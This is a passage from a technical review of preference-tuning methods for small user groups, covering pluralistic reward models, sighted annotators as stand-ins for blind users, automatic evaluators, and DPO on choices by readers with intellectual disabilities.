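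The simulated groups suited the method because the two groups in each pair shared a criterion. Both maths groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, for example, and both review groups valued brevity to some degree. Blind and sighted users probably share many preferences too, such as a dislike of invented details. The method would help less with a need that hardly appears in the majority's choices, such as knowing which side of the pavement is clear.

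The analysis also raises doubt about whether to optimise for the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues prove, under the analysis's assumptions, that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal model would spread its probability most evenly over the possible answers. If the reference model is equally likely to write any answer, this is a group with mild preferences. The method might then not protect a group with a strong shared need, which loses most from pooling.

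### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

Variational preference learning, from Poddar and colleagues, represents each person's hidden type as a short list of numbers instead of sorting people into a fixed number of groups. An encoder network infers these numbers from several pairs the person has labelled, and the reward model uses them along with the text to score answers. The encoder and reward model train together, with a penalty that keeps the hidden types close to a standard distribution. The reward model can then adapt to a new user from a few labelled pairs, without further training. Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimisation uses similar data but has no separate reward model.

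One test used two simulated users who agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the order of the two in between. An ordinary reward model got 95% of all pairs right but only 63% of the pairs on which the users disagreed. Variational preference learning got 100% on both measures.

The other language tests used UltraFeedback, in which answers have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and each simulated user cared about one quality. With two types of user, accuracy rose from 50% for the ordinary reward model to 75%, and with four it rose from 53% to 61%. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so the ordinary model was bound to do badly. The encoder saw between two and eight labelled pairs per user, a realistic number to ask of a new user. They did not tune a language model with these rewards, and tested tuned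 behaviour only in simulated control tasks. In those tasks, choosing the most informative questions achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

The method did much worse in the *PAFO* experiments, where it got 50% of the minority's pairs right on Personal-LLM and 31% on DSP. A reward model with no user information got 57% and 31%. These experiments used a competitor's version of the method, which may not be its best. Another plausible reason for the failure is that the encoder can recognise a type of user only if the training data contain enough people of that type. A few answers from a blind user won't help much if nearly everyone in the training data was sighted.

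*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compensates for the shortage of data about new users by using data from similar ones. Its reward model describes what the user seems to want, turns that description into a scoring guide, and averages the resulting scores with scores based on the histories of the most similar users. This averaging, together with repeated scoring for the user's own preferences, improved results on personalisation benchmarks by about 3%. The benefit to a small community would depend on who counts as similar. If a blind user's history consists mostly of recipes and emails, the most similar users may be sighted people who like the same recipes.

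### Putting the community's name in the prompt

Direct tuning can use group information without a reward model. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) put the name of a Reddit community in front of every prompt during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The model could then learn that members of r/Conservative and members of a liberal forum prefer different answers to the same question about immigration.

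The preference pairs came from upvotes. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a comment counted as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment in the pair and had at least twice as many votes. This gave 1.37 million training pairs, an average of about 7,300 from each of 187 communities, which were grouped into five subject areas. The base model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

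Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4 predict which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given community. It chose answers from the model given the community's name over those from ordinary DPO in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the subject. When the researchers replaced the name with that of a random community, the resulting answers beat those written with the right name only 41% to 48% of the time. The second comparison is more informative because the same model wrote both answers. It shows that the model had learned something specific about each community, at least judging by GPT-4's predictions.

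Human judges gave a similar but weaker result. The researchers couldn't recruit enough community members, so they chose people who resembled members, such as women who used Reddit for r/AskWomen. Of the judges, 58% used the community at least occasionally, and newcomers spent 5 to 10 minutes reading it first. Across eight communities, judges preferred the model with the community's name 46.5% of the time and ordinary DPO 37.1% of the time. The lead was largest for r/Conservative, at 51% to 28%, while results for history forums were mixed. Agreement between judges was modest. They were also guessing what other people would vote for, which shares some of the weakness of asking sighted annotators to imagine being blind.

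Naming the community helped less when the question already revealed it. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the community from the question alone, and the advantage over ordinary DPO was smaller on questions where the classifier was more confident. This is some evidence for the theoretical prediction that pooling harms groups most when their requests look like everyone else's.

### Direct tuning for the worst group or the whole range

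A name in the prompt doesn't stop large communities from dominating the training. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combine the name with changing weights. Their method, group-robust preference optimisation, starts with a weight for each group and computes the DPO loss on a pair from one of them. The higher the loss, the more that group's weight rises, with an adjustment so that small groups don't fall behind merely because their pairs come up less often. The weight then scales the update to the language model. (The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation.)

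In synthetic tests with two groups and 300 preference pairs, the method reduced the worst group's loss more than ordinary DPO did. It also did better than weighting pairs by group size, especially when the groups differed in their preferences as well as their numbers. A test with real opinions used a 2-billion-parameter model and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the one most people in the country had chosen, and the rejected answer was a random other option. With a variant of the DPO loss, the method raised accuracy for the country where it was lowest and narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are similar in size and equally hard to learn, and warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

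A group's loss can be high because its members disagree, even if the model doesn't serve them badly. No model can bring the average loss below 0.67 for a group that splits 60/40 on a typical pair, or below 0.33 for one that splits 90/10. The method could therefore keep adding weight to the divided group after the model has learned all it can about it, instead of shifting weight to a group whose loss could still fall. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that a model trained on that group alone can reach would avoid this.

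The survey test also discarded disagreement within each country, since only the most popular answer counted as preferred. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) presents group distributional preference optimisation, which is designed to preserve that disagreement. The method estimates how common each belief is within the group, then tunes the model on the preferences that go with each belief. In tests on synthetic opinions and real film reviews, the tuned model's output moved closer to the group's spread of views, while ordinary DPO failed to match that spread.

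This is useful when a model has to represent a community's range of opinion, but it may not be what an individual needs. Suppose 70% of blind users want distances in steps and 30% want them in metres. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that used both equally, DPO on their pooled choices would produce a model that uses steps about 4,800 times for every use of metres, which suits 70% of them. A model that picked at random in proportion to demand would suit the user only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). It would do better only if it knew which kind of user was asking. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that such methods generally need explicit group labels. It proposes an alternative that works without them, but acknowledges that pooled comparisons don't determine a unique mix of preferences.

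### Tuning on feedback from real social groups

Most of these experiments used simulated people, but Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Together they gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

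The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models tuned on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, so the source of the labels changed the models' behaviour even with broad demographic groups.

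These scores don't measure whether each model suited its own group. GPT-4o-mini gave a model tuned on Black participants' ratings a lower score for emotional awareness, but those participants had applied a different standard and might have preferred that model. Human experts who checked GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with it 85% of the time, which supports the scores as a general measure. Finding out who benefits would require members of each group to compare the models.

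The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. In a separate test by Ali and colleagues, the toxicity score fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings of each answer, 0.158 when they took a majority vote, 0.146 when they picked one rater at random, and 0.039 when they used only answers on which everyone agreed. The last method did so badly at least partly because it discarded most of the data. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, because averaging did much better than picking a random rater, although both leave one rating per answer. A five-point scale lowered the score by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a two-point scale made from the same ratings. A small community could apply both findings at no extra cost by recording how strongly members feel and keeping every member's judgement.

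Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, using each to train for lower toxicity and greater emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. This favours DPO for small sets of human ratings, but GRPO's result depends on its numerical reward as well as on the algorithm. No arm of the experiment used a generic reward model, so the results don't show what a group would gain by avoiding one.

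### What a small community has to supply

Some methods need labels identifying who belongs to the group, while others need only a record of which choices came from the same person. Nearly all of them also use data from people outside the group.

| Method | Group labels | Group's own data in the tests | What it borrows | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of a pooled reward model | In training | 300 pairs (Personal-LLM) | The pooled model | Simulated users |
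| PAFO | In training | 300 pairs (Personal-LLM) | The pooled model and everyone's pairs | Simulated users |
| MaxMin-RLHF | None, but choices linked by person | About 20% of all pairs for parity | Only the base language model | Simulated users |
| SharedRep-RLHF | In training | 1% to 20% of all pairs | Features learned from everyone's pairs | Simulated users |
| Variational preference learning | None, but choices linked by person | 2 to 8 pairs from each new user | A reward model trained on similar people | Simulated users |
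| Community name with DPO | In training and use | About 7,300 pairs on average | Pairs from related communities | Reddit votes |
| Group-robust preference optimisation | In training and use | 309 to 712 questions per country | Other groups' pairs | Synthetic groups and national surveys |
| DPO on one group's ratings | In training | A share of 5,475 ratings per quality | Only the base language model | Recruited raters |

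The smallest figures all come from simulated users, and real groups would probably need more data. Every simulated user in a group that likes short reviews applies the same rule every time. The experimenters can also measure success with the rule that produced the labels. If 15 real blind people made 20 choices each, those choices would reflect their mobility aids, experience and mood as well as their shared need, and a reward model might attribute one active member's habits to the whole group. Simulated groups also don't show whether people can tell the tuned answers apart or would find them more useful.

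Labels are less of an obstacle for a community with an organisation behind it. A blind people's association already knows who its members are, so it has little use for a method that infers groups from anonymous choices. Its members' time is limited, though. With a few hundred pairs, further training of a good pooled model is a sensible first attempt because it is the simplest method in the table and gave the minority the largest gain in the *PAFO* tests. The association should test the model on members whose choices were all left out of training. If it holds back only a few pairs from each member, it can't tell whether the model has learned what blind users need or only what those particular people like.

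## Blind and low-vision users and the sighted annotators who stand in for them

Blind people are harder to recruit than sighted people, so several research projects have asked sighted annotators to judge answers on their behalf. Those labels are more useful when the two groups' judgements match closely and when someone checks the tuned model with blind people afterwards.

### Where blind and sighted judgements agree

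Two studies of written descriptions seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) had 30 blind and 90 sighted readers rank chart descriptions by usefulness. The researchers sorted the content into four levels: how the chart is drawn, statistics such as the highest value, overall trends, and background such as political context. Both groups of readers generally favoured the two middle levels but differed sharply over the lowest and highest.

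Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, found much more agreement between sighted raters and blind or low-vision raters. Sixteen blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated 68 descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles. The questions covered overall quality, how easily the reader could imagine the image, and whether the details were relevant to the article. The groups' average ratings were significantly correlated on every question, whether or not the sighted participants had seen the image.

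Both results can hold because a high correlation across many descriptions is weak evidence that two groups agree on any particular choice. Suppose sighted readers give five descriptions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and blind readers give the same five 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The correlation is 0.9, yet the groups disagree about which description is best. Kreiss and colleagues' descriptions ranged from very poor to very good, and anyone can recognise a very poor one. In the chart study, the question was which kind of content was most useful. Preference tuning is closer to the chart study, because developers often compare two competent answers that differ mainly in what they include.

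A correlation also does not show whether one group's ratings are higher overall than the other's. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People*, sighted participants rated the instructions as correct, but blind and low-vision participants rated them as less useful than sighted participants did. The blind and low-vision group was small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

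Kreiss and colleagues did find one clear difference between the groups. Blind participants tended to rate longer descriptions higher, with length explaining about 15% of the variation in their ratings, whereas sighted participants' ratings had no relation to length. Labels from the sighted group would therefore not reward a model for writing the longer descriptions that blind participants preferred.

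### Sighted people as assessors instead of writers

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Sightation Counts*, used sighted annotators to build a dataset of diagram descriptions for blind learners. Earlier projects had often paid sighted people to write such descriptions, but writing is slow and tiring, which limits the number of writers, and a model trained on their work may pick up their habits. The chart study also gave reason to doubt that sighted writers know what blind readers need. Kang and colleagues therefore had AI models write the descriptions and asked sighted people only to assess them, which is easier but still requires seeing the diagram.

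The diagrams came from school science materials. Two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, each described every diagram twice, once from a plain request and once after writing questions and answers about the diagram to use as a guide to what mattered. Thirty sighted annotators compared each model's two descriptions for about 1,000 diagrams, rated all four descriptions for qualities such as factual accuracy and succinctness, and picked the best sentence in each.

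These judgements produced 16,000 preference pairs, of which only about 2,000 were direct choices between two descriptions. Another 4,000 paired descriptions from different models and treated the one with the higher average rating as preferred. The researchers created the remaining 10,000 artificially, deleting the sentence an annotator had picked as best to make the rejected version and another sentence at random to make the preferred one. Most of the pairs therefore train a model to keep the sentences that sighted people valued.

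Kang and colleagues chose DPO because a reward model trained on generic data might not represent blind people's preferences. They did not tune a model with a generic reward model for comparison, so their results can't show whether DPO was the better choice. DPO kept the general annotator pool out of the tuning stage, but the preferences used instead also came from sighted people.

Eight blind or low-vision educators from schools for the blind joined at the evaluation stage. Each compared pairs of descriptions for 40 diagrams, rating how succinct and diverse the descriptions were and how useful they would be as a summary or for answering two kinds of question. Kang and colleagues report the effect of tuning as the difference in average ratings divided by the standard deviation, so 0.5 means an improvement of half a standard deviation. The table gives results for models with 2 and 7 billion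 parameters, with and without the guide.

| Quality | 2B | 2B with guide | 7B | 7B with guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succinctness | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| Diversity | 0.87 | 1.08 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Usefulness as a summary | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Usefulness for multiple-choice questions | 0.29 | 0.00 | −0.54 | 0.00 |
| Usefulness for open-ended questions | 1.01 | 0.90 | −0.74 | −0.19 |
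| Mean of the five qualities | 0.49 | 0.52 | −0.17 | 0.01 |

Preference tuning helped the smaller 2B model, especially with open-ended questions, but on average it did nothing for the larger 7B model. With tuning and the guide together, the average gain over the original model was 0.36 for the 2B model and 0.58 for the 7B model. Tuning probably contributed little to the 7B model's gain, since it made almost no difference when the tuned and untuned versions both had the guide. The paper's introduction claims a gain in usefulness of 1.67 standard deviations for the 2B model, which the detailed results don't support.

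Even the smaller model's gain may not come from the preference pairs. Before DPO, both models went through supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 descriptions by GPT-4o mini and a model with 72 billion parameters. The educators compared the original model with the one that had gone through both stages. A 2B model could improve a good deal just by imitating much larger models. The researchers also updated all of the 2B model's weights but trained the 7B model with a method that adjusts far fewer, which could explain some of the difference between the two.

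The sample was also small. The educators judged 320 pairs across nine comparisons, or about 36 per comparison if they divided the pairs evenly. With so few pairs, an effect of 0.2 or 0.3 on a single quality could easily be chance.

Three of the educators separately stressed succinctness, which seems to contradict the preference for longer descriptions in Kreiss and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to the length of the original descriptions. The Wikipedia descriptions averaged 25 words and may have left out details readers wanted, while the diagram descriptions averaged 188 words and may have been too long. A rule such as "blind users prefer short answers" is therefore unsafe to generalise from one task to another.

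### Automatic evaluators and blind users' ratings

For walking directions, Kim, An and colleagues used blind people's views to decide what sighted annotators should check (*Multi-Objective Task-Aware Predictor for Image-Text Alignment*, 2025). This paper is an earlier version of the study cited with the street example at the start. The revised version calls the dataset VL-Guide.

In the first round of interviews, six blind or low-vision people rated instructions overall and on four points: whether the instructions would make them afraid, whether they could act on them, whether they had enough information, and whether the wording was concise. Two of the six and two new participants judged further answers in a second round.

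The researchers then gave 25 sighted annotators a different list, which covered the accuracy of directions, the accuracy of distances, safety, sufficiency, conciseness, invented or irrelevant content, and overall quality. Adding directions and distances made sense because these annotators could see the photographs. But the researchers also replaced "Would this make me afraid?" with a judgement about whether the instructions were safe, and safe instructions can still frighten someone who has to follow them without seeing the road.

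To rate sufficiency, the sighted annotators also had to guess what a blind pedestrian would need to know. Their sufficiency ratings correlated at 0.85 with their overall ratings, the highest of any criterion. Much of the overall score therefore depends on the judgement that sighted people are least qualified to make.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether automatic evaluators could predict people's ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all answer pairs that the evaluator orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The table multiplies τ by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The first two columns of results use general ratings of photo captions, and the last uses blind and low-vision participants' ratings of walking instructions.

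| Evaluator | Flickr8k-Expert | Polaris | Blind users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.2 | 52.3 | −2.30 |
| PAC-S | 55.9 | 52.5 | −0.75 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 52.3 | −3.06 |
| BLIP-S | 57.1 | 54.0 | 10.08 |
| BLIP-S, specialised for blind users | 51.7 | 53.9 | 10.28 |

Ignoring ties, an evaluator that scores 57 orders about 79% of pairs correctly, and one that scores 10 orders about 55% correctly. Scores from ImageReward, a reward model trained on general human judgements of AI-generated pictures, had essentially no relation to what blind participants wanted. Specialisation raised agreement by only 0.2.

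The specialised evaluator's training data help explain this. Kim and colleagues trained it on 11,200 pairs of answers written by GPT-4o mini, one unstructured and one structured, and treated the structured answer as better. The structure was based on what the researchers had learned from blind participants, but no blind person chose between the answers. The evaluator may have learned to recognise a layout without learning what makes directions useful.

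The task changed along with the audience, so the fall from 57 to 10 is weaker evidence than it looks that general evaluators misrepresent blind people. Walking instructions run to several steps and are longer than photo captions. CLIPScore can process only 77 tokens, so it may miss the end of an answer. The ratings are also noisy because there were so few blind raters, which limits how well any evaluator could agree with them.

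In another test, which provides part of the missing comparison, Kim and colleagues paired poor walking instructions with versions that sighted annotators had corrected, and counted how often each evaluator scored the corrected version higher. CLIPScore did so 35% of the time and BLIP-S 45%, both worse than guessing, so these evaluators fail to match sighted people's judgements of walking instructions too. InternLM-XComposer-2.5-Reward, a larger general-purpose reward model, scored the corrected version higher 78% of the time without any special training for blind users.

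The same reward model correctly predicted only 51% of the sighted annotators' preferences from *Sightation Counts*, perhaps partly because many pairs in the dataset differ by a single sentence. This supports Kang and colleagues' decision to avoid a generic reward model for diagrams, though not quite for the reason they gave, since the model couldn't predict sighted people's preferences either. These tests give good grounds for distrusting an untested evaluator on accessibility tasks, but much weaker evidence that it fails because blind people's preferences differ from sighted people's.

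### A reward written from users' criteria

In *PAVE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied VL-Guide's criteria to reinforcement learning. They started with EgoBlind, a dataset of videos that blind people had recorded in daily life, along with questions that blind users had verified. The dataset's reference answers were often accurate but unhelpful. For example, the reference answer to a question about how to open a suitcase was to just open it.

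The researchers rewrote the references around six criteria: accurate directions, accurate distances, safety and actionability, no invented content, sufficiency, and conciseness. These match the list VL-Guide's sighted annotators used, without the overall rating. VL-Guide's blind participants used a different list. GPT-4o mini scored every reference out of 100, and another model revised those scoring below 85. Four reviewers then checked all the questions and answers against the videos.

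The changes affected facts as well as style. When a user asked whether it was clear to cross a street, the original reference answer was "Yes," but the new one warned of a moving three-wheeled vehicle. If the new answer is right, the rewriting removed a dangerous error from the training data, which is a strong reason to have someone who can see the video check the labels.

During tuning, GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct (C, either 0 or 1) and how helpful it would be to a blind user (S, from 0 to 5). The reward combined the two:

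reward = 2C + S / 5

An incorrect answer scores at most 1 and a correct one at least 2, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one, however polished it is. This is a sensible safeguard for people who can't check the answer themselves, as long as the evaluator judges correctness reliably.

The tuning method was a version of GRPO that compared eight answers to each question. Suppose six answers correctly report that the left side of the pavement is clear and get 4 for helpfulness, while two say that the right side is clear and get 5. The correct answers score 2.8 overall, the wrong ones score 1.0 and the average is 2.35. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, even though the wrong ones have better style. If all eight answers are correct, they differ only in helpfulness. The researchers skipped such sets unless the helpfulness scores differed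 by at least two points, and skipped all sets in which every answer was wrong.

The system also chose its instructions based on the question's first word. Questions starting with "how" or "where" led to instructions about location and steps, those starting with "what" led to a request for precise facts, and all others led to a request for a direct decision. The table compares the full system with the same models after ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten references. Helpfulness is GPT-4o mini's score out of 5, and length is the average number of tokens.

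| Model | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.88% → 67.00% | 3.07 → 3.29 | 10.4 → 6.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 59.49% → 63.79% | 3.01 → 3.12 | 11.6 → 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.81% → 55.64% | 2.86 → 2.85 | 14.7 → 7.2 |

Accuracy rose by 4.12, 4.30 and 0.83 percentage points. Reinforcement learning contributed only 0.91, 0.73 and 0.37 points of these gains, or about ten, eight and four more correct answers out of 1,091. The rest came from the earlier changes to the instructions. Rewriting the references had a larger effect, improving accuracy by 2.7 to 7.2 points over training on the originals. But the test also used rewritten references, which gave a model trained on the same kind of answer an advantage.

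Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the largest cut in answer length (50.8%), the smallest gain in accuracy and no gain in helpfulness. Its answers got worse on questions that usually need more detail. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% on "how" questions and from 41.3% to 36.5% on "where" questions, and helpfulness fell on both. Shorter answers save time for screen-reader users, but not if they leave out the step or direction the user asked for.

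Blind people supplied the videos and the questions, which makes the test more realistic than one with invented requests. But Li and colleagues do not report that any blind person judged the tuned models' answers. GPT-4o mini selected the references, assigned the rewards and scored the test, so the models may have learned its particular standard of helpfulness. The measured gains show only that the answers better fit GPT-4o mini's estimate of what blind users want.

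### How errors pass down the chain

These projects put several substitutes between blind users and the tuned model. Interviews with a few people supply the criteria, sighted annotators apply the criteria to produce labels, an automatic evaluator replaces the annotators, and the language model is trained to score well with the evaluator. No single project includes every step, and PAVE goes almost directly from the criteria to the evaluator.

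The people interviewed may not represent blind and low-vision users more widely. VL-Guide's six first-round participants were all aged 48 to 55 and had lost some or all of their sight between the ages of 7 and 20. None named a guide dog as a main navigation aid. Criteria from these interviews could easily miss the needs of younger people, guide dog users or people blind from birth. Collecting more labels from sighted annotators would make their use of the criteria more consistent, but it would not add any needs the criteria missed.

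GPT-4o mini wrote most of VL-Guide's requests from photographs, and 24 sighted annotators decided which ones a blind person might plausibly ask. A perfect answer to one of these requests is of little use to a blind user who would have asked something else. PAVE avoids this problem by using EgoBlind's questions.

Replacing the annotators with an automatic evaluator loses information too. Kim and colleagues trained evaluators on about 1,000 answers that GPT-4o mini had scored for safety, distance and the other criteria, then tested them against sighted annotators' scores. When they reduced each score to high or low, the best evaluator matched the annotators 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A model tuned with such an evaluator would learn very little even about the sighted annotators' views.

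Small errors also add up. Suppose the criteria give the same verdict as blind users on 85% of answer pairs, sighted annotators apply the criteria correctly to 85%, and the evaluator matches the annotators on 85%. If the errors are independent, the evaluator agrees with blind users on only 67% of pairs:

(1 + 0.7³) / 2 = 0.67

Here 0.7 is the 85% that each step gets right minus the 15% it gets wrong. A developer who checked only the last step would see 85% agreement and miss the larger problem. In practice, the errors probably aren't independent. If sighted annotators and the evaluator both undervalue the same kind of detail, they will agree more often while still misrepresenting blind users.

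In *Focus Where It Counts*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sighted annotators with a model trained on records of where people look. It ranked the objects in about 18,000 images by how strongly they draw the eye, and a language model then wrote captions that mentioned the objects in that order. But what catches a sighted person's eye may not be what the intended users, who have low vision, need to hear first. One caption of a kitchen describes two cats as the most prominent elements, which is of limited help to someone looking for the stand mixer. The researchers did check the rankings with low-vision participants, a safeguard that PAVE's helpfulness scores lacked.

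### When stand-ins are worth using

Collecting every label from blind people would be difficult and expensive. Kreiss and colleagues recruited their blind participants through email lists, because blind people are a small part of the population and the usual crowdwork platforms are inaccessible to them. Most blind participants took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, including open-ended questions, and received $75. Most sighted participants took 20 to 30 minutes for the same number of descriptions and received $6.15. At those rates, labels from blind participants cost about 12 times as much.

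Safety is a stronger reason to use sighted annotators. VL-Guide's sighted annotators flagged nearly 1,000 answers for invented or irrelevant details, steps in the wrong order or repetition. Blind participants couldn't tell from the text alone that a detail such as a crossing was invented, and trying unchecked directions on a real street would put them at risk. Sighted annotators should therefore remove factual errors before blind people test the answers.

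Blind people are still the right judges of usefulness, as in the street example at the start. *Sightation Counts* had blind educators judge usefulness for classroom tasks when it evaluated its models, but its training pairs came from sighted people's preferences alone. A project could instead use sighted labels to discard inaccurate descriptions, then let blind participants choose between the accurate ones. The German text simplification project tuned its model directly on choices by members of its target group.

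If even that is too expensive, blind people can at least judge the finished model. If ten participants each compared 20 pairs of answers, they would give 200 judgements. If they preferred the tuned model's answers 60% of the time, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Paying the participants $75 each would cost $750.

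## Direct tuning on the choices of readers with intellectual disabilities

Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, showed pairs of simplified German texts to 15 of the intended readers, people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities, and asked which text in each pair they understood better. They then used DPO to tune three language models on the readers' choices. Four experts in text simplification judged the same pairs, and the researchers tuned a second set of models on those judgements. The experts found that some of the models tuned on their choices had improved, but the readers found no improvement in the models tuned on theirs. The readers' choices were so inconsistent that probably no method could have learned much from them.

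### How the researchers collected the choices

Gao and colleagues chose DPO because they considered RLHF with PPO too demanding in data and computation, and because DPO let them collect every choice before training began. They tuned each model for the group as a whole rather than profiling individual readers, because they consider such profiling unethical for people with intellectual disabilities and say many jurisdictions prohibit it. They did not argue that a generic reward model would misjudge these readers. They also trained no reward model for comparison, so their results can't show whether DPO served the readers better or worse than a reward model would have.

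The three base models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and two of them had extra training on German text. Each went through supervised fine-tuning on 3,600 examples of professionals rewriting a sentence from Austrian news in easier German. The fine-tuned models then wrote 20 simplifications each of 8,000 further sentences. Thirteen people with a background in computational linguistics paired up versions of the same sentence by the same model. They looked for faithful, grammatical versions that gave the same information but simplified the sentence in different ways, for example by splitting it or by paraphrasing. In nearly 80% of the pairs, both versions gave the same information. The resulting dataset, HF4ATS, has 3,009 pairs that both groups judged.

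The readers used a simple web page on a tablet. It showed two short texts, each with a button labelled "I understand this text better". It left out the original sentence so that there was less to read. A coordinator read the instructions aloud and demonstrated the task. Two of the experts saw the same page as the readers, while the other two also saw the original sentence. The page put the two texts in random order each time.

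### How consistent the choices were

Some pairs came up twice for the same person, and others went to several people. The researchers aimed for 40 to 45 pairs of each kind per person. They measured each person's agreement with their own earlier choices by Cohen's kappa, and agreement within each group by Krippendorff's alpha. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When chance agreement is 50%, as it is here if neither text has an advantage, kappa is

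(share of choices repeated − 0.5) / 0.5

so a kappa of 0.30 means that a reader made the same choice again 65% of the time.

| Measure | Readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier choices (kappa) | −0.045 to 0.300 | 0.376 to 0.755 |
| Agreement within the group (alpha) | −0.016 to 0.019 | 0.248 to 0.536 |
| Choices that went to the left-hand text | 36.65% | 47.44% |
| Held-out choices predicted after DPO | 44% to 52% | 61% |

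The ten readers with a kappa score averaged 0.07, which means they repeated about 53% of their choices. This slight consistency could be luck. If all ten had guessed every time, each score would typically have fallen within about 0.15 of zero, and the average within about 0.05.

The last row of the table gives what Gao and colleagues call the win rate, the share of held-out pairs on which the tuned model's implicit reward is higher for the text the person chose. Guessing would get 50%. Each group had about 300 test choices, so the standard error is about three percentage points. The experts' models clearly did better than chance. Two of the readers' models did no better than chance, and the third did slightly worse.

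The readers' inconsistency limits how well any model could have predicted their choices. Suppose a reader picks the text they find easier with probability q on every pair. They then repeat their choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², so a repeat rate of 53% gives a q of about 0.63. Even a model that knew each reader's preferences perfectly would predict only 63% of their choices. A single model for the whole group can at best predict what most readers choose on each pair. The same calculation with the readers' highest alpha, 0.019, limits such a model to 57% accuracy, compared with 75% to 87% for the experts. These limits are rough because the study had few shared pairs, but they make win rates near 50% unsurprising.

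### What people thought of the tuned models

In the final test, people compared new texts from each model before and after DPO. One of the people who had made the original pairs assembled 50 pairs for each of the six tuned models, leaving out unsuitable texts. The four readers with the highest kappa scores judged the readers' models, and the four experts judged the experts' models. The supremacy score is the share of pairs in which a person chose the text produced after DPO. One reader chose the tuned Llama model's text in 20 of the 50 pairs, a score of 0.40. Someone guessing would choose it 20 times or fewer about 10% of the time, so this score alone is weak evidence that the reader preferred the earlier model's texts.

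| Base model | Readers' scores | Readers' total out of 200 | Experts' scores | Experts' total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoLeo-Llama | 0.36, 0.40, 0.56, 0.46 | 89 | 0.74, 0.46, 0.68, 0.72 | 130 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.38, 0.50 | 79 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.54, 0.56 | 100 |
| LeoLM-Mistral | 0.42, 0.48, 0.58, 0.40 | 94 | 0.68, 0.44, 0.52, 0.56 | 110 |

Three of the four readers mostly preferred the models before DPO. The researchers then took a majority vote on each pair and tested whether the DPO version won significantly more than half of the pairs. It did not for any model tuned on the readers' choices. Among the models tuned on the experts' choices, it did for DiscoLeo-Llama, but for LeoLM-Mistral only when the researchers excluded one expert as an outlier. That expert had the highest kappa of the four and preferred the earlier version of all three models, so the result for LeoLM-Mistral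 is fragile.

The significance test was one-sided, so it could detect improvement but not harm. Across all three models, the readers chose the DPO text in 262 of 600 comparisons, or 44%. If every choice had been an independent guess, a total that low would occur about once in a thousand times. The choices weren't fully independent, since four people judged each pair, but the readers were probably not guessing throughout. Tuning with DPO on their group's choices seems to have made the texts slightly worse for them.

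Tuning on the experts' choices changed the texts more than tuning on the readers' choices. A standard readability formula for German non-fiction scores texts from about 4 (very easy) to 15 (very difficult), based on sentence length and the share of long words. Before DPO, the three models' texts averaged 5.9 to 6.5. Tuning on the experts' choices lowered the averages to between 4.0 and 4.8, while tuning on the readers' choices lowered them only to between 5.7 and 6.2. The experts therefore seem to have favoured short words and sentences consistently enough for the models to learn the pattern.

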